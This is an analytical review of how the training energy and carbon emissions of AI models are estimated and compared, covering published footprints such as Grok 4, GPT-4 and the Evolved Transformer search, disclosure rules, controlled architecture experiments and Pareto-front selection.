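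This total is still rough. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the factor for other hardware at 1.74, which would lower the total to about 132,000 tonnes. But small gas turbines often emit more than 0.49 kg per kWh, and at 35% efficiency, burning the gas alone would emit about 180,000 tonnes. Making the hardware would add about 8,000 tonnes at the rate used in the Moshi study.

The GPU-hours are the least certain input. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as often vague and warns of significant uncertainty. Both estimates appear to use the same 246 million hours, so if that number is off by a factor of two, both totals are too. The difference between the totals reflects only the later steps of the calculation.

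Different methods distort the ratio between the published footprints of Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 154,000 tonnes, is 17 times the 8,930 tonnes Meta reported for Llama, but Grok 4 took only eight times as many GPU-hours on the same type of chip. The rest of the ratio comes from Epoch AI's wider boundary and Grok 4's more carbon-intensive power supply. With Epoch AI's power and overhead factors, Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours would use about 39 GWh. At the carbon intensity implied by Meta's figures, that is about 16,300 tonnes, nearly double what Meta reported.

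### Models whose developers publish little

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training energy, and the two estimates in the table differ by a factor of up to 2.9. The difference seems to come mainly from energy use, although Masley attributes most of it to carbon intensity. Ludvigsen assumes that 25,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days. At rated power, the GPUs alone would use 21.6 GWh in 90 days. At 0.24 kg per kWh, that gives exactly 5,184 tonnes, the Index's figure. Ludvigsen's own totals also imply about 0.24 kg per kWh, the Californian average. The higher estimate therefore seems to include more equipment, and both probably depend on the same leak.

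Masley uses 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4, partly because that figure could also cover development and hardware. Multiplying the Index's figure by 2.2, which Masley cites as Epoch AI's median ratio of total development compute to final-run compute, gives 11,400 tonnes, and including manufacturing might raise that to 14,000. The same number can therefore describe either a final run with a wide range of equipment counted or a whole project with a narrow range, so readers need to know which one a quoted figure covers.

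Stanford HAI also guesses where models were trained, inferring the cloud provider from known partnerships and the region from where the team works. A team in San Francisco may train its model in Iowa or Texas, so this method can assign the run to the wrong grid. The calculator adds error too. When Patterson and colleagues compared its results with their own figures for the same models, the ratio ranged from 0.53 to 1.64, even though they knew the hardware and could choose the nearest region.

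Without published GPU-hours, an outsider has to estimate the training compute before estimating the footprint. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI uses hardware details or counts operations where it can, and otherwise infers compute from benchmark scores by comparison with models whose compute is known. Inferring from scores overestimates the compute of a developer that trains more efficiently, because its models score higher than others trained with the same compute.

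Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs. That count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

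On H100s, which Nvidia rates at 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit work, 10^26 FLOPs would take about 70 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. With Epoch AI's factors for Grok 4, the run would use about 90 GWh, less than a third as much as Grok 4. Anthropic also trains on other chips, so these figures indicate only the rough scale. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, and doesn't specify how much the largest ones used. It suggests that estimates for closed models may be several times too high, but it doesn't provide a correction factor for other companies.

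### The Evolved Transformer search

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues calculated that an automated architecture search had a footprint of 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 equivalent. In that search, a Google team had trained some 15,000 candidate designs for a total of 979 million steps and found an improved translation model called the Evolved Transformer. The estimate became the best-known footprint in machine learning, but it was 88 times too high, and many people then applied it to the wrong activity.

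Google had not published the power draw of its TPUs, the custom chips that ran the search, so Strubell and colleagues calculated what the search would have used on a server with eight P100 GPUs. The large version of the original Transformer takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on such a server, so 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours. At 1,515 watts and a PUE of 1.58, this comes to 656 MWh. They converted this to emissions using the average carbon intensity of American electricity.

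Patterson and colleagues, who included the team behind the search, found that this calculation overstated the computing needed for each step. To save computing, the team had tested its ideas on the base version of the Transformer, which takes 2.3 times less computing per step than the large one. It had also used batches one eighth the size. Together these differences reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7.

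They then replaced the hypothetical GPUs with the TPUs Google had used, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per watt. The data centre, in Georgia, had a PUE of 1.10. Its grid was about as carbon-intensive as the American average, so location made almost no difference.

| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Large models on P100s (Strubell and colleagues) | 2.19 million | 284 t |
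| Small models on P100s | About 117,000 | 15.2 t |
| Small models on Google's TPUs in Georgia | 32,633 | 3.2 t |

Only the first correction fixes a mistake about what the search did. The second replaces an average data centre with an unusually efficient one. A university running the same search on P100s would have emitted about 15 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary details were spread across several sections of the Google paper.

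A cross-check could have revealed the error. Strubell and colleagues' table also lists the search as taking 32,623 hours on a single TPU, which is almost exactly right. If the figure of 2.19 million GPU-hours were also right, one TPU would have done the work of 67 P100s, but Patterson and colleagues measured the TPU as only four to five times faster.

The estimate of 626,000 pounds became more misleading as others repeated it. Strubell and colleagues had listed the search in a table headed "Training one model (GPU)", directly below the 192 pounds for an ordinary Transformer. In one of many examples that Masley collects, a headline in *MIT Technology Review* equated the possible emissions from training one AI model with the lifetime emissions of five cars. The Sustainable Agency, a marketing firm, attributed the 626,000 pounds to GPT-3, which did not exist when Strubell and colleagues made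 the estimate.

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report that some research papers made the same mistake, confusing the emissions from the search for the Evolved Transformer with those from training it once. They write that training it takes 120 TPU-hours and emits 2.4 kg of CO2e, so those papers' figures were too high by a factor of 120,000. But the 2.4 kg deducts clean power that Google bought on the same grid in the same hour. Without that deduction, the figure is 14.3 kg, according to their 2021 paper. Strubell and colleagues made no such deduction in their estimate for the search, so the factor is about 20,000 when both figures are calculated the same way.

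Google later used the Evolved Transformer in its chatbot Meena, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that this cut emissions by 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search emitted. The saving is hypothetical because nobody trained Meena with the older design. When Patterson and colleagues measured both designs on TPUs, they found that the newer one used 25% less energy, which would make the saving about 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

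### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In a 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then fall before the end of the decade if everyone in the field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, efficient cloud data centres, and locations with clean electricity.

The main example in "The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" compares the original 2017 Transformer with Primer, a 2021 design that matched its quality scores. The better design cut energy use by a factor of 4.2, newer chips by 13.7 and a lower PUE by 1.4, for a combined factor of 83. Moving to a location with cleaner electricity brought the total reduction in emissions to a factor of 747. The paper also compares GPT-3 with GLaM, a later Google model that scored better. GLaM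 used 2.8 times less energy and its power supply was about five times cleaner, so its emissions were 14 times lower.

These examples hold quality roughly constant, but developers have used most of the efficiency gains to train larger models. The estimated energy of the largest training runs rose about 240-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Training GPT-3 used about 0.012% as much electricity as Microsoft consumed in 2020, while Grok 4's 310 GWh would have been almost 3%.

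The evidence for a plateau was weak even in 2022. Patterson and colleagues measured machine learning's share of Google's electricity use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and found it was between 10% and 15% each time. But Google's total consumption grew from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so a steady share meant that machine learning was using more energy. They suggested that limited budgets might have helped keep the share stable, but AI budgets are now much larger.

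Nobody publishes the worldwide total for training, so the forecast cannot be tested directly. According to Stanford HAI, global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If hardware became 40% more efficient each year, the rate Masley gives, the power needed to run that capacity grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 13-fold in three years. Training's total emissions have almost certainly risen, since they could have stayed flat only if training's share of the capacity, or the carbon intensity of its electricity, had fallen sharply.

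Patterson and colleagues can fairly reply that the field never met the condition of their forecast. xAI's gas turbines emit more than five times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as the Oklahoma site where Google trained GLaM, which emitted 0.088 kg. The efficiency gains were also real, and Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in model capabilities. But total energy use can rise even when each result takes less energy, and Patterson and colleagues underestimated how much more training developers would want to do.

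### Cars, flights and users

Comparisons with everyday activities help readers unfamiliar with tonnes of CO2e, but the result depends heavily on the chosen unit. Patterson and colleagues put a round trip between San Francisco and New York at 180 tonnes for a whole passenger jet and 1.2 tonnes for one passenger. GPT-3's 552 tonnes is therefore equivalent to about three round trips by a whole jet, or about 460 by a single passenger. Strubell and colleagues used 0.9 tonnes per passenger, which would raise the passenger figure to more than 600.

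Comparisons with cars raise similar problems. Strubell and colleagues put the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, or about 57 tonnes. The AI Index gives 63 tons for the same car because it converted the pounds to American short tons of 2,000 pounds, and it plots this beside Meta's 8,930, which is in metric tonnes. The 10% error is small next to the uncertainty in the models' own figures, but easy to avoid. The Index's text also describes Grok 4's emissions as more than one car's lifetime total, although its own estimate equals the lifetime emissions of more than 1,200 cars.

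Masley objects that such comparisons set a product with hundreds of millions of users against one person's activities. Masley argues that training is like manufacturing, so its emissions should be divided among the users. Dividing 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4's training among 100 to 200 million weekly users gives 75 to 150 grams per user, about as much as making one CD. Making an iPhone 16 emits around 52 kg. For a newer model, Masley divides an assumed 80,000 tonnes among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and gets 89 grams each.

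The objection is valid for personal choices. Knowing that a chatbot's training emitted as much as several hundred flights doesn't help someone decide whether to use it. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues similarly divided the training emissions of GShard, a translation model, among an assumed two billion potential users and found that each user's share was less than the emissions of a text message.

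The result depends on the number of users, though, and the worked examples use high figures. GShard's two billion were potential users. Masley also divides Grok 4's 154,000 tonnes by ChatGPT's 900 million users to get 171 grams per user, assuming the two products have similar audiences. With 30 million users, each one's share would be about 5 kg. Companies also replace their models often, so a regular user accumulates a share of each new model's training footprint, as well as the footprint of the electricity used for every answer.

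Dividing by users does not change how much a training run emits. A company's climate accounts and decisions about where to train should use the total. Comparisons between architectures should too, since per-user figures would make a wasteful design in a popular product look better than an efficient one with few users. Publishing the total and the number of users separately lets readers use either measure.

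### What developers must disclose

Disclosure is poor across the field. Fewer than 0.2% of Hugging Face repositories mention energy or emissions, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing resources used if they do not know it. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs.

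The rule does little for public comparison, because providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request but do not have to publish it. The Act requires energy figures, not emissions, and is unclear about whether failed runs and experiments count. It lets the European Commission set a common method of calculation.

Two published footprints are comparable only if readers can put them on the same terms. That takes at least the following information for each:

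- the exact model, and which runs the figure includes (final training, post-training, experiments, synthetic data)
- the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours they ran
- the total FLOPs and the number format, as a check on the hours
- the electricity used in kWh, the equipment it covers, and whether the developer measured or estimated it
- the PUE and any other multiplier, listed separately
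- the location and dates of training
- the carbon intensity and its source, before any deduction for purchased clean power
- emissions from making the hardware, as a separate figure with the assumed lifetime

The figures for Google's models in the 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues come closest to this standard. The paper lists the chips, training days, measured power, PUE, location, month and carbon intensity, and mainly omits emissions from experiments and from manufacturing the hardware. Meta's disclosure for Llama 3.1 gives the GPU-hours and rated power, so a reader can recalculate the energy by assuming a factor for the power used by the rest of the server. For Grok 4, even the GPU-hours are an outsider's estimate.

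## Comparing architectures in controlled experiments

Published footprints cannot show which architecture uses less energy, because the models also differ in size, training data, hardware and developer. A controlled experiment trains models that differ only in architecture. This is hard to do well, and the result can depend on when training stops, the initial weights and how well the settings suit each model.

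### What a fair test keeps the same

A controlled comparison should train every architecture on the same examples, with the same preprocessing and image size, and evaluate them all on the same test set. It should run them on the same chip, with the same software versions and number format, and measure the energy used by the same equipment every time.

The number of chips also affects the energy used in training. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports this energy for one weather-forecasting model, FourCastNet, trained on different numbers of GPUs.

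| GPUs | Examples per batch | Energy on A100s | Energy on H100s | Time on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 121 kWh | 116 kWh | 105 hours |
| 16 | 16 | 145 kWh | 145 kWh | 32 hours |
| 32 | 32 | 176 kWh | 174 kWh | 21 hours |

Going from 4 to 16 GPUs with the same batch size raised energy use by 20% on the A100s and 26% on the H100s. Switching between the chips changed it by at most 4%. Training one architecture on 4 GPUs and another on 16 could therefore produce a 20% gap between two equally efficient designs.

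Batch size is harder to choose. If every model uses the same batch size, a small model may leave much of the GPU idle while a large one uses it fully. Letting each model use its own most efficient batch size is closer to what a careful user would do, but finding that size takes extra runs, and changing it can affect accuracy.

### When to stop training

Training every model for the same number of epochs favours those that need little energy per epoch, even if they learn slowly. Researchers can instead train each model until it has used a fixed number of kilowatt-hours and compare accuracy, or train each to a target accuracy and compare the energy used. With the second method, the ranking can depend on the target, which some models may never reach.

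In *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture*, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024) tried all three rules on five sizes of LeNet, an early convolutional network. LeNet-1 is the original, and LeNet-5 has five times as many filters in each layer. The table gives their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The energy figures are sums of power readings, in thousands. They can be compared within the table but not reliably converted to kilowatt-hours.

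| Network | Energy for 50 epochs | Energy to reach the target | Test accuracy with equal energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 97 | 57 | 98.7% |
| LeNet-2 | 90 | 44 | 99.0% |
| LeNet-3 | 145 | 36 | 98.9% |
| LeNet-4 | 152 | 36 | 98.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 167 | 25 | 98.9% |

LeNet-5 used the most energy over 50 epochs but the least to reach 99% accuracy on the training images. It needed 4 epochs, while LeNet-1 needed 12. When the networks used equal energy, LeNet-2 was the most accurate, but only by about ten images out of 10,000.

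Another experiment used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy stops improving. This is common in practice but makes the comparison noisy. LeNet-2 stopped after 12 epochs at 97.9% accuracy, while LeNet-3 continued for 56 epochs and reached 99.3%, using 4.6 times as much energy.

Larger differences can persist when the rule changes. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher also trained a Bayesian version of each network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. Over 50 epochs on the digits, the Bayesian networks used two to five times as much energy as the ordinary ones and were less accurate. On average, they did worse under all four rules.

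A target accuracy is usually the best rule for choosing an architecture, because it fixes the quality the user needs, but the target has to be high enough to be useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher set it at only 50% because their cloud account cut off longer runs.

Researchers can avoid committing to one rule by reporting accuracy and cumulative energy use for every epoch, so that readers can apply their own. This method is imperfect because many training schedules lower the learning rate towards a planned end, so a model halfway through a long run is often less accurate than one that has finished a run half as long.

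### Starting weights and training settings

Many experiments start from pretrained weights, which someone else has trained on a large dataset. This is a sensible way to compare models for a new task if every candidate has had similar pretraining. Cortes and colleagues' experiment probably did not meet this condition.

Using the same learning rate and other settings for every model can make a comparison unfair, because the settings may suit one architecture and not another. Tuning each model separately avoids this, as long as every candidate gets a similar tuning budget.

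An experiment in *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures* (Xu, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) shows that a badly suited training recipe can ruin a comparison. Xu and colleagues compared VGG16 and VGG19, plain stacks of 16 and 19 layers, with ResNet50, a 50-layer network with shortcuts that carry data past groups of layers. The models started from pretrained weights. Judging by the parameter counts, the researchers froze the original convolutional layers and trained only new layers on top. They ran each combination of model and dataset three times on a cloud machine with one P100 GPU and recorded the energy with CodeCarbon. The table gives the results from the machines in Oregon.

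| Dataset | Model | GFLOPs (forward pass) | Energy (kWh) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 21.3 | 0.058 | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 26.7 | 0.049 | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 6.7 | 0.106 | 30.2% |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 46.3 | 0.088 | 94.3% |
| MNIST | VGG19 | 58.6 | 0.093 | 94.0% |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 16.3 | 0.189 | 88.6% |

ResNet50 used about twice as much energy as VGG16 with roughly a third of the FLOPs. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences in energy mainly to the number of trainable parameters. ResNet50's new layers had 25.2 million on CIFAR-10, where each VGG network's had 18.9 million, and 50.3 million on MNIST. The experiment therefore changed the added layers as well as the architecture. But those layers need few operations, and even with their backward pass included, ResNet50 needed less than half as many FLOPs as VGG16 on CIFAR-10. ResNet50's many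 small layers may have left the GPU idle some of the time.

The accuracy figures are a bigger problem. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, ResNet50 scored 30%, 22% and 10% at the three cloud locations. Xu and colleagues suspect a software fault in the 10% case. A ResNet in a later experiment reached 90% on the same dataset, so the low scores reflect the training set-up rather than the architecture's limits. The measurements show how much energy this set-up used, but not how much it takes to train a useful ResNet50.

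### Repeated runs

Energy varies from run to run, so a small gap between two models may be chance. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, and each model runs n times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

standard error = s × √(2 ÷ n)

If the standard deviation between runs is 5%, the standard error of the difference between two architectures' means is about 7% with one run each, 4% with three and 1.3% with thirty. A gap smaller than twice the standard error is weak evidence that the architectures differ.

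Xu and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 with the same type of GPU, VGG19 used about 15% less energy than VGG16 in Oregon and South Carolina but 12% more in Taiwan. They attribute the differences between locations to how CodeCarbon estimates carbon intensity, but that would change only the emissions, not the energy used. Ordinary variation between cloud machines is a more likely cause.

### Five classifiers and three graphics cards

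The most carefully repeated of these experiments is by del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *How to use model architecture and training environment*. They aimed for 30 runs of each configuration, after warming up the GPU for ten minutes. They left five minutes between runs and randomized their order so that a temporary fault would not affect only one model. After removing failed runs, outliers and other unusable data, they kept 1,225 of the 1,630 runs.

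The architecture comparison used five pretrained classifiers, which were trained with the same settings to tell whether a chessboard square was empty or occupied. Only the new top layers were trained at first, then the whole network. The F1 score, which is 1 at best, combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The table shows the median results on an RTX 3090.

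| Model | GFLOPs (forward pass) | Energy per image (J) | Time GPU was busy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 23% | 0.97 |
| NASNet Mobile | 0.37 | 0.34 | Under 50% | 0.98 |
| ResNet50 | 2.53 | Between 0.14 and 0.34 | 78% | 0.96 |
| Xception | 2.96 | 0.34 | 60% | 0.98 |
| VGG16 | 10.53 | 0.39 | 90% | 0.99 |

MobileNet V2 and ResNet50 used at least 18% less energy than the other three, and their F1 scores were at most 3% lower. MobileNet V2 used 64% less energy than VGG16. Del Rey and colleagues call the loss in quality negligible for many uses. However, a drop from 0.99 to 0.96 quadruples the shortfall from a perfect score, which a user might notice. The task is also easy, and the accuracy gaps could be wider on a harder one.

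The study classes the rank correlation between FLOPs and energy as strong, meaning between 0.70 and 0.89, but there are large exceptions. NASNet Mobile needs an eighth of Xception's FLOPs but used the same energy. VGG16 needs 53 times as many FLOPs as MobileNet V2 but used only 2.8 times the energy.

The main weakness is the measure of energy. Some architectures trained for much longer than others, so del Rey and colleagues divided each run's energy by the number of images it processed. This removes the effect of training length, even though longer training uses more energy. The 18% saving is therefore per image processed, not per finished model, and an architecture that needed twice as many epochs would look no worse.

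They also trained MobileNet V2 on two other cards. The RTX 3070 used 44% less energy than the RTX 3090, and the much older GTX 750 Ti used 32% less. The RTX 3090 is so powerful that this small network kept it busy less than a quarter of the time. The RTX 3090 was the more efficient choice only for VGG16.

The oldest card, the GTX 750 Ti, probably loses its energy advantage when the rest of the computer is included. The power readings cover only the card, and the GTX 750 Ti took almost three times as long as the RTX 3090. If the rest of each computer drew more than about 25 watts, the GTX 750 Ti would use more electricity overall.

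### A segmentation network in a classification test

The models in a comparison should also suit the task. In *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, Garrab, Boughriou and Ben Sassi (2026) trained six models once each on CIFAR-10, on a desktop computer without using a GPU. CodeCarbon estimated the emissions using Ontario's carbon intensity of 39.49 grams per kWh, so dividing the emissions by that figure gives the electricity used.

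| Model | Emissions (g CO2e) | Electricity (kWh) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 1.76 | 0.045 | 84% |
| EfficientNet | 4.67 | 0.118 | 81% |
| Simple convolutional network | 6.02 | 0.152 | 80% |
| VGG16 | 8.22 | 0.208 | 83% |
| ResNet | 12.34 | 0.312 | 90% |
| VGG19 | 15.64 | 0.396 | 78% |

Garrab and colleagues conclude that U-Net offers the best balance of accuracy and emissions. But U-Net was designed for segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, rather than for classifying whole images. The first half of the network shrinks the image, and the second half enlarges it again to produce a full-sized map of labels. CIFAR-10 requires only one label per image, so the second half serves little purpose, and U-Net needs an added classification layer.

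The paper describes U-Net as a design for dense prediction but does not explain how it was adapted for classification. A standard U-Net is far larger than a simple convolutional network, yet this one used less than a third of the energy. It was probably a much smaller version or trained for fewer epochs, and in either case the result is weak evidence about U-Net as an architecture.

The other five are classifiers, but only the simple network is an obvious match for CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixel images. The usual versions of VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet are designed for much larger photographs and, unless adapted, shrink small images so much that little detail survives. Well-tuned versions of all three families exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the scores of 78% to 83% for VGG and EfficientNet suggest that the recipe limited their accuracy.

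The paper does not give the number of epochs, the batch size or the starting weights, so readers cannot tell which stopping rule it used. It states that training the larger models produced emissions up to two orders of magnitude above those of the lighter ones, but its totals differ by a factor of nine at most, and training accounts for almost all of each total. Because each model had only one run, the ranking is weak evidence even for this desktop processor.

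### How much the recipe matters

Differences in the training recipe can be as large as those between architectures. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images using one A100 GPU. They used Carbontracker to measure energy use, which averaged 0.394 kWh per epoch over three ten-epoch runs. At that rate, the 300 epochs they took as a typical full run would use about 118 kWh.

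The 118 kWh figure is an extrapolation proportional to the number of epochs. Training this network for 90 epochs, another common choice, would take about 35 kWh. That difference is slightly larger than the 3.1-fold gap between ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/32 in Cortes and colleagues' experiment. The longer run usually gives a more accurate model, but a comparison that trained one architecture for 90 epochs and another for 300 would mostly measure the difference in training length.

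Even the energy per epoch depends on more than the architecture and the chip. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on an A100 at 969 images a second, or 22 minutes an epoch. A GPU drawing its full 400 watts for that long would use 0.15 kWh. Wilson and colleagues' figure is 2.7 times as high. Carbontracker also counts energy used by the CPU and memory, and may have included data-centre overhead. But slower data loading or a more precise number format could account for much of the gap.

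The assumed training recipe also affects estimates of the whole field's energy use. Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers trained about 46,000 models on ImageNet from 2017 to 2025, using 5.46 GWh. They call this a strict lower bound, but it assumes 300 epochs for every run. At 90 epochs, the same number of models would have used 1.64 GWh.

Training on less data can save energy without changing the architecture. Wilson and colleagues cite two methods that remove 25% to 30% of ImageNet's training images with no loss of accuracy. With the same number of epochs, this should cut the 118 kWh to between 83 and 89 kWh, not counting the energy needed to decide which images to remove.

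Experiments with pretrained weights also depend on the energy used to produce those weights. Based on this figure, producing ImageNet weights for a network like Xu and colleagues' ResNet50 could take several hundred to a thousand times the 0.11 to 0.13 kWh that it used on CIFAR-10. Many users can share the weights, which spreads out that energy use, but a new architecture has none until someone trains it.

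### Dense and mixture-of-experts language models

Language models are expensive to train repeatedly, so controlled comparisons of their architectures usually report FLOPs or GPU-hours instead of kilowatt-hours. Studies that measure energy tend to compare different sizes of a single architecture. For example, *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a formula for the training energy of different configurations of BERT.

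*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models. It covers 64 trained configurations with 93 to 590 million active parameters. Some are dense, and the others have 4, 16 or 32 experts, with one active for each token. The usual rule gives the same number of FLOPs for models with equal active parameters trained on the same number of tokens.

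Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours to train as their dense counterparts. Average utilisation fell from 35.7% for the dense models to 22.0% with 32 experts. Dag and colleagues attribute this to their own software, which they did not optimise for every configuration. The difference in energy is probably smaller than the difference in time, because a GPU draws less power at lower utilisation.

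This comparison holds the amount of data fixed but not the quality of the model, and the extra experts made the models better at predicting text. One pair of English-only models comes close to equal quality. The model with 190 million active parameters and 32 experts, trained on 16 billion tokens, needed 0.878 bits to encode each byte of a test text (lower is better). A dense model with 349 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, needed 0.891. The rule gives 1.8 × 10^19 FLOPs for the first model and 6.7 × 10^19 for the second.

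If the model with 32 experts also took 1.69 times as long per FLOP, it would have needed a little under half the dense model's GPU-hours. This rough estimate comes from only one pair of models and assumes that dense models of both sizes run equally efficiently. But it shows how the conclusion can reverse, with the mixture of experts slower when the models are compared at equal data and faster when they are compared at roughly equal quality.

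Comparisons at equal compute also don't settle which architecture uses less energy, because equal FLOPs do not guarantee equal energy. One set of models in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) has about 6.5 billion total parameters and a fixed budget of 2.86 × 10^21 FLOPs. Raising the share of active experts from 9% to 16% improved text prediction from 0.4665 to 0.4571 bits per character (lower is better), so this share matters even when FLOPs are equal.

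In measurements of trained models in use, the energy comparison between a mixture of experts and a dense model depends heavily on whether the experimenter matches total or active parameters. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a dense model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a Qwen 3 mixture of experts with 30 billion, of which only about 3 billion are active. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) instead matched active parameters, at about one billion, and found that the mixture of experts used up to 54% more energy because its expert layers ran on slower GPU routines.

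### Attention and recurrent layers

Attention needs more computation per token as a text gets longer, whereas state-space models and other recurrent designs update a fixed-size summary of the text at each token. Recurrent designs should therefore save the most energy on long texts, but direct evidence on training energy is scarce.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) roughly compares the training speeds of Olmo 3, which uses attention, and a hybrid that combines attention with recurrent layers. Olmo 3, with 6.8 billion parameters, processed 8,000 tokens a second, while the larger hybrid, with 7.7 billion, processed 7,700. If both drew the same power, the hybrid would use about 4% more energy per token. It would then use less energy overall if it needed at least 4% fewer tokens to reach the same quality.

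None of these studies reports measured training energy for two types of language model at equal quality. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier Allen Institute paper, covers both dense models and a mixture of experts, but these differ in size and in the number of training tokens. Claims that one type of language model takes less energy to train than another therefore still depend on FLOPs, speed or GPU-hours.

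### Which findings hold across hardware

ResNet and VGG16 appear in three of the image experiments, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how well a ranking from one experiment holds in the others. A ratio above 1 means that ResNet used more energy than VGG16.

| Experiment | Hardware | ResNet's energy relative to VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One P100 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, with a plug meter | Server with eight V100s | 1.15 to 1.35 |
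| del Rey and colleagues, per image | RTX 3090 | 0.82 or less |
| Garrab and colleagues | Desktop CPU | 1.5 |

The order reverses between the P100 and the RTX 3090. Hardware could explain this, but so could the differences in image size, trained layers and software. However, Xu and colleagues used the same models and data in both of their tests, and ResNet50's disadvantage was much smaller on the V100 server. On that server, ResNet50 used slightly less energy than VGG19 on CIFAR-10 (1.70 kWh against 1.73 kWh). The choice of meter matters less here, because CodeCarbon read 42% to 46% below the plug meter for every model and gave nearly the same ranking.

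The energy ranking of NASNet Mobile and Xception also differed between cards. They tied on the RTX 3090, but Xception used more energy on the RTX 3070. MobileNet V2 used less energy than VGG16 on both cards, although its saving grew from 64% to 81%.

A more consistent result is that VGG19's extra layers increase energy use without improving accuracy over VGG16. VGG19 was less accurate than VGG16 in all five of Xu and colleagues' pairings of dataset and location, and in Garrab and colleagues' test. It used 13% to 17% more energy than VGG16 in the two plug-meter tests and nearly twice as much on the desktop CPU.

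The experiments also consistently show, on several kinds of hardware, that using more energy does not reliably improve accuracy, and that FLOPs can be a misleading measure of energy use when the models come from different families. The exact savings, such as 18% or 64%, apply only to the chip, software and training recipe with which they were measured.

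## Choosing an architecture by accuracy and energy

A good comparison reports the accuracy of each architecture and the energy used to train it. If one design is the most accurate and takes the least energy to train, the choice is easy. More often, the most accurate design uses more energy than some of the others, and someone has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra energy.

### The Pareto front

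One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and energy and better on one of them. The models that no other model dominates make up the Pareto front. The table shows five invented models for a task with ten equally common classes.

| Model | Training energy | Accuracy | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 kWh | 10% | Yes |
| B | 1 kWh | 90% | Yes |
| C | 2 kWh | 89% | No, B dominates it |
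| D | 4 kWh | 94% | Yes |
| E | 12 kWh | 95% | Yes |

Model B is more accurate than C and uses half the energy, so there is no reason to choose C if only accuracy and energy matter. Model A does no better than guessing, but it is on the Pareto front because it uses the least energy. We can use the front to rule out bad choices, but not to choose among the remaining models.

*Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of language models that answer medical questions, also criticises the front for giving almost no information about the models that are not on it. This matters if a dominated model has some other merit, for example if C runs much faster than B once trained. Partovi Nia, Ghaffari and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier for Performance Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore add dimensions to the front, so that fewer models are dominated. The dimensions can include the resources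 used in training, accuracy and the delay before a trained model answers.

They also propose a version for noisy measurements, since a small error can move a model on or off the front. An accuracy of 90% on a test set of 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the one-point gap between B and C is fairly reliable, but a gap of 0.3 points would not be.

### Scores that combine accuracy and energy

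Many papers combine accuracy with energy or emissions in a single score. Xu and colleagues divide accuracy by training energy, so a higher score is better. Garrab and colleagues divide emissions by accuracy to get "emissions per accuracy point", so a lower score is better. That name is misleading because they write accuracy as a fraction. U-Net's score of 2.10 grams is its emissions divided by an accuracy of 0.84, which is equivalent to 0.021 grams per percentage point.

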